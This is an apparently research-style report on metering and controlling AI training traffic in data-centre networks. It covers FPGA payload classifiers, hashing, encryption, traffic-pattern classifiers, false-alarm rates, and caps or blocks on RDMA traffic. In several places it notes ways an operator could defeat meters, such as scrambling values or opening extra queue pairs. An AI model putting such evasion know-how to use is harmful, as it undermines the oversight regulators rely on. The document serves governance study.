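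The classifier flagged packets that consisted entirely of executable code 97.83% of the time, and 89.35% of the time when the executable was only part of a larger message. Throughput and latency looked the same with and without the classifier, apart from small variations that Heer and colleagues attribute to other traffic in the shared cluster. The classifier used 4.2% of the FPGA's lookup tables (LUTs), the small units of logic that make up its circuits.

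The preprint mentions the false-alarm rate but does not give it. A 100 Gb/s link carries about 3 million full-size packets per second, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise 3,000 false alarms per second. Missed packets matter less because, if misses were independent, two packets from the same executable would both escape detection only about 0.05% of the time.

Heer and colleagues trained the classifier to separate compiled malware from spreadsheet data, images and text files, which differ in obvious ways. A governance meter might instead have to separate gradients from activations, the intermediate values that pass between a model's layers. Both are long runs of similar-looking numbers, and 64 bytes hold only 32 of them at two bytes each. Combining guesses over the 1.5 million packets of a gradient transfer would help if each guess were even slightly better than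 chance. But an operator could defeat such a meter by scrambling the numbers with a simple fixed rule before sending them.

BALBOA flags packets but doesn't block them. Blocking on content would require holding each packet until the classifier had processed its last word of data. At 800 Gb/s, the packet would take 42 nanoseconds to arrive, and the classifier would take another 44 if a faster version kept the same delay. The total of 86 nanoseconds is close to the 100-nanosecond delay that added only 25 microseconds to the 254-stage all-reduce described earlier.

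The encryption engine sits in the data path and uses AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. It takes 10 clock cycles per word, which the preprint lists as 25 nanoseconds, though 10 cycles at 250 MHz would be 40. Either way, the engine filled the link and added negligible delay. Heer and colleagues also ran AES in software on all 16 cores of a server processor. The software reached about 3,600 megabytes per second (29 Gb/s) on gigabyte-sized buffers and much less on smaller ones. They acknowledge that part of the gap came from how the test started work on the processor.

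The engine uses AES in its simplest mode, ECB, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately. This suits a pipeline because no block has to wait for another. ECB is insecure for most purposes, though, because identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, which reveals patterns in the data. Network encryption normally uses GCM, which avoids this problem and also detects tampering. Hardware can process GCM in parallel too, but needs extra circuits.

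In a third test, BALBOA prepared data for a recommendation model on its way to a GPU. It set negative numbers to zero, took logarithms and reduced large values to a fixed range. The data arrived at 8,500 megabytes per second, the most the server's internal connection allowed. One processor core doing the same work managed about 700. Simple arithmetic on every value in a payload is practical at these speeds if each step can accept a new word on every tick.

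### From 200 to 800 Gb/s

Some of the same researchers have since doubled the link speed. *SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source FPGA card whose RDMA engine filled a 200 Gb/s link for both reads and writes. User-written circuits called stream compute units sit on the data path. In one test, four flows, each passing through its own unit, shared the link equally and filled it. The basic design used less than 15% of the FPGA's logic, leaving plenty of room for a meter.

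*SCENIC* also shows that a circuit can do more per packet than the small cores on a commercial card. At 200 Gb/s, a full-size packet takes 167 nanoseconds to arrive, or about 65 cycles of SCENIC's 391 MHz clock. Ramhorst and colleagues say this is enough time to run congestion control on every packet, whereas NVIDIA's BlueField-3 can't run its programmable version that often at line rate.

The evidence for heavy payload processing at 200 Gb/s is weaker. The most demanding example in *SCENIC* splits database tables among four GPUs by hashing their key columns, and it ran on an older 100 Gb/s card. It was up to 6.7 times faster than software. The hashes only determine which GPU gets each row, so they don't need the resistance to forgery that a compliance record would.

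Ramhorst and colleagues leave 400 Gb/s for future work. They list one commercial FPGA card, from MangoBoost, as offering up to 400 Gb/s with room for user-written logic, but warn that MangoBoost's documentation may describe features the company hasn't yet shipped.

The table gives a rough calculation of what faster links would require, for one direction of a link. Its last row represents a custom chip, which can run at a higher clock rate than an FPGA.

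| Link | Bus width | Clock | Bus capacity | Smallest frames per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 512 bits | 250 MHz | 128 Gb/s | 0.6 |
| 400 Gb/s | 1,024 bits | 400 MHz | 410 Gb/s | 1.5 |
| 800 Gb/s | 2,048 bits | 400 MHz | 819 Gb/s | 3.0 |
| 800 Gb/s | 1,024 bits | 1 GHz | 1,024 Gb/s | 1.2 |

The 2,048-bit bus has enough raw bandwidth for 800 Gb/s, but it can't quite keep up if every packet has to start in a new word. A full-size RoCE packet is 4,158 bytes long without the preamble and gap, so it fills sixteen 256-byte words and a small part of a seventeenth. Those seventeen words take seventeen clock ticks, or 42.5 nanoseconds, but the next packet arrives after 41.8, so the meter would fall behind by nearly 2%. With the smallest frames, it could accept only a third of the packets.

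The remedy is to let a new packet begin in the same word where the last one ended. The circuit then has to find and read up to three or four headers in one tick, wherever they fall in the word. This takes more logic and makes a high clock rate harder to reach, but engineers have done it for headers. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya (2026), cites two FPGA parsers, one from 2011 that ran at 686 Gb/s and one from 2018 that exceeded 1 Tb/s.

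Payload circuits can be copied instead. A 2,048-bit word contains four of BALBOA's 512-bit words, so four copies of the classifier could process it in parallel. They would take up about 17% of the FPGA that BALBOA used, but would have to run at 400 MHz instead of the 250 MHz that Heer and colleagues tested. Seven copies at 250 MHz would also be enough, using about 29% of the FPGA. Because the copies would sit beside the main path, they could finish packets in any order without disturbing the traffic.

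A designer can also send the classifier less data. In FENIX, a system by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), a programmable switch extracts a few features from the traffic and an FPGA runs a neural network on them. The FPGA can't take in features as fast as the switch can produce them, so FENIX uses a partly random rule to limit how many the switch sends.

### Why hashing takes dozens of cores

A meter could also record a hash of each payload without interpreting it. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code (32 bytes for the widely used SHA3-256). Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. An inspector could later ask the operator for the original data and check that it matches the recorded hashes.

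SHA3-256 is harder to pipeline than BALBOA's encryption. It takes in the data in blocks of 1,088 bits and mixes each block into an internal state with 24 rounds of scrambling. The next block can't begin until all 24 rounds are complete, because it starts from the state they produce. A core that does one round per tick at 400 MHz needs 60 nanoseconds per block, so

1,088 bits ÷ 60 ns ≈ 18 Gb/s

An 800 Gb/s link would need about 45 such cores for each direction, and a 400 Gb/s link would need 23. A 4,096-byte payload takes up 31 blocks after padding, and one core takes 1.9 microseconds to hash them. Hashing doesn't have to delay the packet, because the card can forward it while a core hashes a copy.

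Extra cores can't speed up the hash of one long message. In the Llama example, a single core would need about 2.8 seconds to hash one GPU's 6.3 gigabytes of gradients, which cross a 400 Gb/s link in 0.13 seconds. To keep up, the card would have to treat each packet as a separate message and give it to the next free core. The packet hashes for the whole transfer would total about 49 megabytes. Tree hashing repeatedly hashes groups of these hashes until a single 32-byte hash covers all 6.3 gigabytes.

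Cankaya estimates that parsing and hashing 400 Gb/s of traffic would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, AMD's KU15P. The estimate assumes that each hashing core handles 34 Gb/s and uses about 5,500 LUTs. Twelve cores would handle about 410 Gb/s and use 13% of the chip, and parsing would use another 5% to 10%.

The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because a 34 Gb/s core that does one round per tick would need a 750 MHz clock, which is very fast for an FPGA. That speed is more plausible if the core does two rounds per tick or works on two messages at once. Even 18 Gb/s cores of the same size would fit for one direction. At 400 Gb/s, hashing would take up 24% of the chip, for a total of about 29% to 34%. At 800 Gb/s, hashing alone would take up 47%, and covering both directions would need nearly all of the chip before any parsing.

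This estimate covers only the logic. A working prototype would also have to bring 400 Gb/s onto the chip, share packets among the cores and keep every core running at its intended speed. Hashing a random sample would be much easier. One 18 Gb/s core could hash about 2% of the packets in one direction at 800 Gb/s, or more than 500,000 per second.

### Can anyone check the hashes later?

A hash is useful only if somebody can reproduce the data behind it. Cankaya points out that operators don't usually keep packet headers, so nobody could check a hash of the whole packet. The meter would have to hash the payload alone or store the headers as well, which would roughly triple the inspector's storage. The meter would also need the sequence numbers to recognise retransmitted packets and leave them out of the tree.

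Gradients are a difficult case because they add up to so much data. If each of the 16,384 GPUs in the Llama example sends 12.6 gigabytes per step, the cluster sends about 206 terabytes every 6.2 seconds, or nearly 3 exabytes per day. No operator would keep that much data in case an inspector asked for it.

The operator could instead repeat part of the training to produce the gradients again. But computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few bits. The new gradients would work equally well for training but have completely different hashes. Cankaya suggests that the meter could store a few sampled blocks of data itself, so an inspector could accept a close match. Alternatively, the operator could record enough about the software and conditions to repeat the computation exactly, which Cankaya considers more speculative. Hashes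 work much better for stored files, such as datasets and saved models, because their bytes don't change.

### How fast are the encryption engines on current cards?

Many network cards have built-in encryption circuits, but the published comparisons tend to give ratios instead of speeds. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites a test in which a BlueField card ran IPsec, a standard for encrypting IP packets, ten times as fast in hardware as in software. In another test, an FPGA card outperformed software by a factor of about 19 with 64-byte packets and 483 with 1,500-byte packets. Neither result shows whether the card filled its link, because slow software can also produce a large ratio.

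Older results are mixed. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (Liu, Maltzahn and Ulmer, 2021) reports that encryption was one of the few tasks at which a 100 Gb/s BlueField-2 beat ordinary servers. Heer and colleagues say that BlueField encryption circuits can't fill the card's link, based on their own early tests and a 2022 paper on BlueField-2, which is two generations old. None of these works gives a speed in Gb/s for the encryption circuits on a 400 or 800 Gb/s card, which an operator would need to know before encrypting a training fabric.

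### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides different fields depending on where it happens. The table shows what a meter on the cable could still read.

| Method | Still readable | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Software encrypts the data before sending it | All packet headers | The data |
| IPsec, transport mode | IP addresses and congestion marks | UDP and RDMA headers, and the data |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | Addresses of the two tunnel ends | The original IP header and everything after it |
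| MACsec, which encrypts each link separately | Ethernet addresses | IP header and everything after it |

Packet sizes and timing remain visible in every row unless the operator adds padding or dummy traffic. A byte counter for the whole port still works under IPsec, but a counter for each queue pair fails because IPsec hides the queue pair number. A meter inside the card can still count by queue pair if it reads the headers before the card encrypts them. With MACsec, each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next link, so a meter inside a switch could read everything.

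Classifiers that rely on content cannot work on properly encrypted data, because it looks random. Security companies often rely on the handshake that sets up an encrypted connection, as Deri and Cardigliano describe in *Line-Rate Cybersecurity*, a paper on classifying encrypted traffic at 100 Gb/s. The handshake probably helps less on a training fabric, where all the machines run similar software and a queue pair may stay open for a long time after a single handshake.

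Hashing still works on encrypted traffic, because a hash of the encrypted bytes commits the operator to them just as firmly as a hash of plaintext would. An inspector would also need the key to read the contents. Cankaya notes that the server usually holds the keys, so the operator could save them and hand them over after the session ends.

This fails if the keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. If the chip discards a key after use, nobody can decrypt the recorded traffic. The inspector could insist on unencrypted links, or put the meter in the middle of the connection to decrypt and re-encrypt everything, but the second option would be more complex and probably slower. Metering software could also run inside the protected environment, but then the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

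For now, the problem mainly concerns NVIDIA systems. According to Cankaya, NVIDIA plans to extend protected environments across its processors, GPUs and NVLink, while Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips don't encrypt the links between accelerators. As of April 2026, Cankaya believed most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal networks, and expected low-overhead encrypted RDMA to require NVIDIA's Rubin generation or later.

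## Can traffic patterns tell training from other work?

Encryption hides the contents of packets but usually leaves their sizes and timing visible. From these, an analyst can work out how much and how regularly each card sends data, and often where it sends it. Large training jobs have distinctive traffic patterns, which engineers already use to find network faults. But the patterns don't reliably indicate how much computation a job does, and even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms across a large cluster.

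### What the card has to record

The meter has to extract features, the measurements that summarise the traffic, as the packets pass. Classification can happen later, so the card mainly has to count.

| Feature | Work at line rate | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per interval | Add each packet's length to a counter | Bursts and idle periods |
| Message sizes | Read the length in the first packet of each write | Bulk transfers or small requests |
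| Operation codes | Keep a separate counter for each code | The mix of reads, writes and acknowledgements |
| Who talks to whom | Keep a counter for each pair of addresses | Rings and other groups of cards |
| Periodicity | Nothing beyond the byte counts | The length of a training step |

Tracking message sizes takes the most memory. Sorting messages into 32 size ranges, with an 8-byte counter for each, takes 256 bytes per queue pair. A ring job with a few queue pairs therefore needs very little memory, but 33,000 queue pairs would need 8.4 megabytes, far more than the 1.5-megabyte cache on NVIDIA's small cores. Message sizes can also be misleading, because communication libraries usually cut a large exchange into chunks. The number of bytes sent between two quiet periods is often more informative than the size of any one message.

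The interval between readings matters too. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used for developing language models, took readings only every 60 seconds and notes that this smooths out bursts shorter than a second. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, a 60-second average would hide the quarter-second burst in each 6.2-second step and show a 400 Gb/s link at a steady 4% of capacity. With ten readings per second, each burst would appear in two or three readings.

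An analyst can then look for a repeating pattern with autocorrelation, which compares the series of readings with a delayed copy of itself:

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t+k) − m) ÷ Σ (x(t) − m)²

Here x(t) is the number of bytes in interval t, m is the average and k is the delay in intervals. For the Llama job, r(k) would peak near k = 62, or 6.2 seconds. Testing 600 delays on ten minutes of readings takes about 3.6 million multiplications per card. For all 16,384 cards, that comes to about 100 million per second, which one ordinary processor core could handle.

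### What training traffic looks like

Training software repeats nearly the same sequence of computation and communication at every step. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), this makes training traffic predictable in fine detail, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is predictable only in aggregate. Training traffic is also bursty, and its highest peaks occur when several transfers overlap.

*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) shows how repetitive training traffic is. Data parallelism produces many large transfers of equal size at fixed intervals, and some transfers are gigabytes in size. The paper's simulator ran 120 times faster on a GPT-type model by skipping periods when transfer rates were stable, with an average error of 1% in the time each transfer took. Traffic on a real cluster is less regular because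 servers fail and some GPUs run slowly.

A meter on the network card misses exchanges within a single layer because they usually stay on NVLink. Exchanges between pipeline stages, or between specialised sub-networks (experts), involve medium-sized messages, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). Data parallelism is the easiest to spot from outside because it moves the most data and usually spans the widest part of the network.

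The same paper describes inference traffic as small to medium-sized messages that must arrive quickly. An exchange between experts, for example, moves a few megabytes per operation, far less than a gradient exchange of several gigabytes in training. The clearest cases should therefore be easy to tell apart.

### Studies built to find faults

Alibaba Cloud already infers the structure of training jobs from their traffic. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that rents out more than 40,000 GPUs and a similar number of network cards, and runs about 2,000 training jobs at once. Alibaba cannot see its customers' models, so its software infers which network paths a job depends on from the bursts of traffic that occur when the job's cards synchronise, typically about every 30 seconds. It then sends test messages along those paths to find faults.

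Over six months, the system found 4,816 network failures. Its failure reports were correct 98.2% of the time, and it caught 99.3% of the failures that occurred. These figures measure how well the system detected network failures, not how well it could identify a type of job. Alibaba sells the service for training, so the system doesn't have to distinguish training from other work. Customers also have no reason to disguise their traffic from a system that keeps their jobs running.

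With flow records from every card, an analyst could group the cards by job, since cards that exchange traffic probably belong to the same one. Within a job, the regularity and size of the transfers suggest which kind of parallelism produced them, and the gaps between gradient exchanges mark the training steps. Fault-diagnosis software already uses this approach on training platforms.

Other diagnostic tools get more detail by using data from the job's own software. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) breaks down traffic by queue pair and matches the queue pair numbers with logs from the application's communication library. The test used eight servers with one GPU each. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) puts the monitor inside the library, where it can track changes over microseconds. A regulator could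 use either method only if the operator ran the right software and supplied honest logs.

An outsider without such logs has to infer the workload from its traffic. Avesani and colleagues do the reverse, deriving traffic from a known model and training configuration, but they note that published accounts often omit how the operator split up the model and where the accelerators were. Different configurations can produce similar traffic, and an analyst without labelled examples has little to test a guess against.

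The closest study built for governance, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), uses readings from GPUs instead of the network. They collected nine readings per second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using 30 seconds of readings, and did almost as well with five seconds. One input was traffic in and out of each GPU over the server's internal bus, but the result doesn't show how well a network meter would work alone.

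### Why bytes do not measure computation

Even if a classifier correctly labels a job as training, a regulator may want to know the job's size, because proposed rules often set limits on total computation. Traffic doesn't measure computation directly. *Switching Efficiency* (2026) and similar traffic models calculate traffic from the AI model's dimensions and how the operator splits it up, but computation also depends on how much text the AI model processes.

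Each worker in a ring all-reduce sends one of its N pieces at each of 2(N−1) stages, so a worker with G bytes of gradients sends a total of

2(N−1)/N × G

This formula does not include the number of training examples. A group has one gradient per parameter to send whether it processes a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) or a million before the exchange.

Computation, by contrast, grows with the number of tokens. Running a token through a model, called the forward pass, takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about twice as much computation. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

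Suppose two jobs each train the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, with 128 copies of the model. Job A processes ten times as many tokens per step as Job B.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 16 million | 1.6 million |
| Gradient bytes sent per GPU per step | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Gradient bytes sent by the cluster in 1,000 steps | 206 million GB | 206 million GB |
| Operations in 1,000 steps | 3.9 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

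The byte counters would show the same total for both jobs, although Job A does ten times as much computation. Timing could help distinguish them on identical GPUs, because Job B's steps would be much shorter and its bursts closer together. But if Job B ran on GPUs a tenth as fast, its bursts could also be 6.2 seconds apart, and the two records would look almost the same.

An analyst who knows the type and number of GPUs can set an upper limit on the computation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so 16,384 of them can do no more than about 10²⁰ in 6.2 seconds. Job A uses about 39% of that. But this limit depends only on the chips and the elapsed time, so an inspector could calculate it without a network meter.

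Traffic is better evidence of the model's size. If the records show rings of 128 cards and 206 terabytes of gradient traffic per step, an analyst who assumes two bytes per gradient can estimate that the model has about 405 billion parameters. If each gradient took four bytes instead, the estimate would be twice the true size.

Some traffic does grow with the number of tokens. When a job splits the model's layers into pipeline stages, each stage sends activations to the next. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token are about 33 kilobytes at each boundary between stages. Each copy of the model in Job A handles 125,000 tokens per step, so it would send about 4.1 gigabytes forward across each boundary per step, compared with 0.41 gigabytes in Job B. An analyst who could isolate this traffic and knew the model's dimensions might be able to estimate the computation. The card's total traffic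 would be less useful because most of it is gradients.

The amount of traffic per unit of computation also depends on the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. A conventional model of the same size would produce roughly the same volume of gradients for the same number of copies, but would need about 18 times as much computation per token. The form of data parallelism also affects traffic. In another common form, GPUs store only slices of the model and collect the rest when they need it, which sends about 50% more data for the same computation.

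Traffic that looks like training doesn't prove that any training took place, because it can be generated without training a model. *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads* presents GPTraffic, a test system that predicts training traffic and reproduces it on programmable network hardware. It is meant to let researchers study congestion and faults without paying for a full training cluster.

### Inference, mixed jobs and shared equipment

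*RAPID-LLM* notes that inference largely reuses the communication patterns of training's forward pass. Exchanges between pipeline stages or experts are therefore weak evidence of training. Gradient exchanges are stronger evidence, because ordinary inference computes no gradients.

Inference can still produce very large transfers. A language model saves intermediate results for each token it has read so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Some operators process prompts on one group of servers and generate replies on another, so they have to send these results across the fabric. For Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per value, the results take up about 516 kilobytes per token. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would produce 52 gigabytes. If eight GPUs shared the transfer, each would send 6.5 gigabytes, which is close to each GPU's 6.3-gigabyte share of the gradients in the training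 example.

Other features should usually distinguish the two. Cached context goes one way, from the servers that process prompts to those that generate replies, and its size and timing depend on what users ask. Gradients circulate among the same cards at regular intervals. The difference would be smaller for a service that processed batches of similar documents on a schedule. Some scientific simulations also exchange equal amounts of data at every time step, so regularity alone doesn't prove that a job is training.

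Reinforcement learning is harder to label because it combines training and inference. The model generates answers, software scores them, and the training system updates the model and sends the new version back to the servers that generate answers. Suppose each cycle takes ten minutes, eight of them spent generating answers. A classifier that judged each 30-second period separately might reasonably label 16 periods as inference and four as training.

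A rule based on computation would then have to specify whether generating answers counts. If the system trains once on each token it generates, each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so generation is about a quarter of the computation. It can still take most of the time, because GPUs usually generate text less efficiently than they process it in bulk.

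Traffic is also harder to classify when jobs share switches. In *SAKURAONE*, the switches recorded only the combined traffic of one section of the cluster, so the study could not assign it to individual jobs. While one large job was near its peak, a second job on six servers was using the same section, and traffic between servers and switches varied from 254.5 to 626.9 gigabytes per second within a few seconds.

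Two jobs that share a card can also obscure each other's traffic patterns. If one sends a burst every 6 seconds and the other every 10, their combined pattern repeats every 30 seconds. Counting traffic by queue pair separates the connections, but they still have to be matched to jobs. Liu and colleagues describe how Alibaba puts each customer's traffic in a separate virtual network. A label for that network would identify the customer, but the customer might be running several jobs.

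### How many false alarms would a good classifier raise?

A classifier's accuracy in a test is a poor guide to how far its alarms can be trusted, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the traffic it examines that comes from training. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99% of training and 99% of other work, and checks each of 100,000 network cards once.

| Cards doing training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
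|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |

If the cluster were doing no training, the classifier would still flag about 1,000 cards. Repeating the check every hour would produce 24,000 false alarms per day, and repeating it every 30 seconds would produce nearly 2.9 million.

The share of a classifier's alarms that are correct depends on how common training is. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. About 97% of its alarms were correct in their tests, where training made up more than half of the data. If only 1% of 100,000 cards were running training, the same error rates would produce 989 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

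Classifying whole jobs instead of individual cards would reduce false alarms. In a cluster with 40,000 cards and 2,000 jobs, none of them training, a 99%-accurate classifier would raise about 400 false alarms if applied to each card and about 20 if applied to each job. A very large training run lasts for weeks or months, so a regulator looking for one can also wait for more evidence and ignore an alarm that lasts for a minute.

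Repeated checks reduce errors only if the errors are at least partly independent. If each check had a 1% false alarm rate and the errors were fully independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be one in a million. But a scientific simulation that looks like training in one check will probably still look like training an hour later. The classifier would make the same mistake each time, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

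A second kind of evidence can be more useful. The monitor in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* reports a network fault only if bandwidth falls by more than half and the backlog of unsent data exceeds twice its previous maximum. For governance, Baker and colleagues propose power meters and other sensors as a layer separate from network taps. If each method had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, requiring both to raise an alarm would reduce the false alarms on 100,000 cards from 1,000 to 10. But the combined system would miss more training, because both methods would have to detect it.

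An unwilling operator could also alter its traffic, so error rates measured on cooperative jobs would no longer apply. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify chip activity from non-invasive measurements, such as power use, when a state is trying to conceal it. They suggest that temporary access to the operator's code could help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples from the same cluster. Inspectors could use these to measure a traffic classifier's false-alarm rate on that cluster's work before relying on its alarms.

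## Can traffic be throttled or blocked without breaking the job?

Once an inspector or classifier identifies forbidden traffic, a device on the fabric can act on it in three ways. It can refuse the connection before any data moves, which stops the job before it starts. It can limit how fast an established queue pair sends, which slows the job down. It can also drop packets in transit, which will usually crash the job if sustained.

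### Refusing the connection

Two network cards can't exchange RDMA traffic until software at each end has created a queue pair and learned the other end's queue pair number, network address and memory keys. *SHIFT* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on surviving network-card failures, describes how programs exchange these details over a separate channel, typically an ordinary TCP connection. An admission rule would act at this stage. Software outside the tenant's control, perhaps on a DPU, would check each connection request against a list of permitted machines and refuse requests involving any other machine.

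The check comes before the first packet, so it adds no delay to the traffic. A refused job fails at startup, when it has no progress to lose. But the rule can depend on which machines want to connect and how many already have, not on what they later send. Training jobs keep their queue pairs for a long time, so a mistaken approval could last for weeks.

Fault-tolerance software such as SHIFT makes traffic harder to limit or block. For every queue pair a program creates, SHIFT automatically creates a backup on another network card in the same server and leaves the backup idle until the first card fails. A rule that limited the number of queue pairs would therefore count each connection twice. The rule would also have to cover every card in the server, because SHIFT would treat a block on one card as a fault and move the traffic to another.

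### Pacing a queue pair

A card paces a queue pair by leaving longer gaps between its packets. The rest of the transfer waits in the sender's memory, so pacing causes no loss. A common way to set the pace is a token bucket, which holds permission to send. The bucket fills at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of b bytes, and each byte the card sends uses up one byte of permission. If the bucket starts full, a transfer of size S, larger than b, takes about

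(S − b) ÷ r

or the time the link itself needs, whichever is longer.

An uncapped 800 Gb/s link moves 100 gigabytes per second, so a 10-gigabyte transfer takes 0.1 seconds. With a cap of 80 Gb/s and a very small bucket, it takes 1 second. A 1-gigabyte bucket reduces that to 0.9 seconds. With a 10-gigabyte bucket, the whole transfer goes through at link speed in 0.1 seconds, and the cap has no effect unless another transfer follows before the bucket refills.

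Training traffic comes in bursts, so the size of the bucket matters as much as the rate. In the Llama example, each GPU sends 12.6 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, an average of only 16 Gb/s. An 80 Gb/s cap with a 12.6-gigabyte bucket would never slow it. With the same cap and a very small bucket, the exchange would take 1.26 seconds instead of 0.25 on a 400 Gb/s link, which lengthens the step by at most 16%. Slowing this job 100-fold would take a cap of about 160 megabits per second (Mb/s) per card. Capping one card in each ring would be enough, because the ring moves at the speed of its slowest link. For the same reason, a wrong setting on one card could slow a permitted job just as much.

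The NVIDIA interface that Khalilov and colleagues used for PCM can control live traffic only by setting the rate of each queue pair. It has no setting for a whole card or job, so a meter would have to divide a card's allowance among its queue pairs and adjust the shares as they open, close or go idle. If each queue pair got the full allowance instead, a program could get ten times the allowance by opening ten queue pairs.

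Unlike a counter, the cap can't run as a separate routine beside the congestion control, because both would control the same rate. The congestion control code would have to include the cap and use the lower of the cap and the rate it calculates.

The interface expresses the rate as a fraction of link speed in a 20-bit format. If the smallest step is 1/2²⁰ of link speed, it is about 0.76 Mb/s on an 800 Gb/s link. That is fine enough for an 80 Gb/s cap but too coarse for the strictest limits governance researchers have proposed.

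Slow pacing shouldn't set off the card's retransmission timer, because the timer doesn't start until a packet is sent. But the communication library may have its own timeout. If that timeout were ten minutes, a 12.6-gigabyte exchange would need at least 168 Mb/s, so a job slowed by a factor of 100 would be close to failing. An operator who knew about the cap could lengthen the timeout.

### Dropping packets

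If a meter starts discarding every packet from one queue pair in the middle of a gradient exchange, the receiver acknowledges nothing and the sender's timer expires. The sending card then retries, up to a limit of at most seven retries. If the limit is seven, the card gives up after about half a second with the 67-millisecond timer described earlier, or about 9 seconds with the 1.07-second timer.

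The card then posts an error completion and puts the queue pair into an error state. Software has to reset the queue pair before using it again. The all-reduce can't finish without that connection, so the other GPUs wait and the job hangs or aborts. The operator restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and loses all the work done since then.

*An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* describes a test in which a port went down. Bandwidth stayed at zero for about 10 seconds while the hardware retried, and then the paper's own library moved the traffic to another port. In a training job for a 70-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's standard library survived brief faults but hung when a fault outlasted the retries.

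For the 16,384 GPUs in the Llama example, a 10-second stall wastes about 46 GPU-hours. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a crash loses 15 minutes of work on average, or about 4,100 GPU-hours, plus the time to restart.

A meter could instead drop only the packets that exceed a cap, which network engineers call policing. The job might survive, but RoCE recovers from packet loss so inefficiently that the job would probably run well below the cap. Pacing packets at the sender enforces the same cap without that lost throughput.

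Dropping packets can also fail to keep data out if the meter discards acknowledgements instead of data packets, because the receiving card has already written the data to memory by the time the sender reports an error. Lin, Zhou and colleagues point out that the sender can't distinguish this case from one in which the data never arrived. A block therefore has to drop the data packets themselves. It does the least damage if it starts with the first packet, because the job then fails at startup, much as it would under an admission rule.

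### Caps meant to stop training and allow inference

Some governance proposals would slow training on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. One groups a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast connections inside the pod and severely limited communication beyond it. The other sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

Scher and Thiergart analyse pods in the most detail. Pods are meant to let a data centre show that it isn't doing a large training run without revealing its code, data or model weights. Each pod would have 128 chips connected to each other at 400 Gb/s or more, but links between pods would carry only 1 Mb/s in each direction. They suggest special network equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting, which inspectors could check in person or with security cameras. A pod might also need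 a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links.

This kind of cap needs no per-packet metering because the slow port itself limits the traffic rate. NVIDIA's rate control would be a poor substitute because its smallest step on one 800 Gb/s card is about three-quarters of the allowance for an entire pod.

Scher and Thiergart derive the 1 Mb/s cap from the 810 gigabytes of gradients that each pod of GPUs sends every 6.2 seconds in the Llama example. From published tests of existing methods, they estimate that developers could compress the gradients 100 times and exchange them 100 times less often. A pod would then send 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or about 13 megabytes per second. Slowing this by another factor of 100 gives roughly 130 kilobytes per second, which they round to 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 Mb/s. Text inference needs about 85 kilobytes per second, so it just fits. The margin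 is small because compression and less frequent exchanges would cut the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic from 1.5 million to about 150, and the cap is set about 100 times below the remaining training traffic.

They also check pipeline parallelism, in which each pod would hold different layers and pass activations to the next. With 128 pods and a model designed to send little between layers, the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised this to 1,250, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

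The cap would also hinder permitted work. Loading the 810-gigabyte Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that generate images, audio or video might need more bandwidth than the cap allows. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text and adding oversight for those that handle larger files.

The cap would also make inference across several pods impractical. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro et al., 2026) describes services that use hundreds or thousands of accelerators, with separate ones for reading prompts and generating replies. At 516 kilobytes of saved results per token, the cap would let through one token's results every four seconds. For a 100,000-token prompt, moving the saved results from one pod to another would take almost five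 days. Both stages would have to stay in the same pod, which might make the service less efficient.

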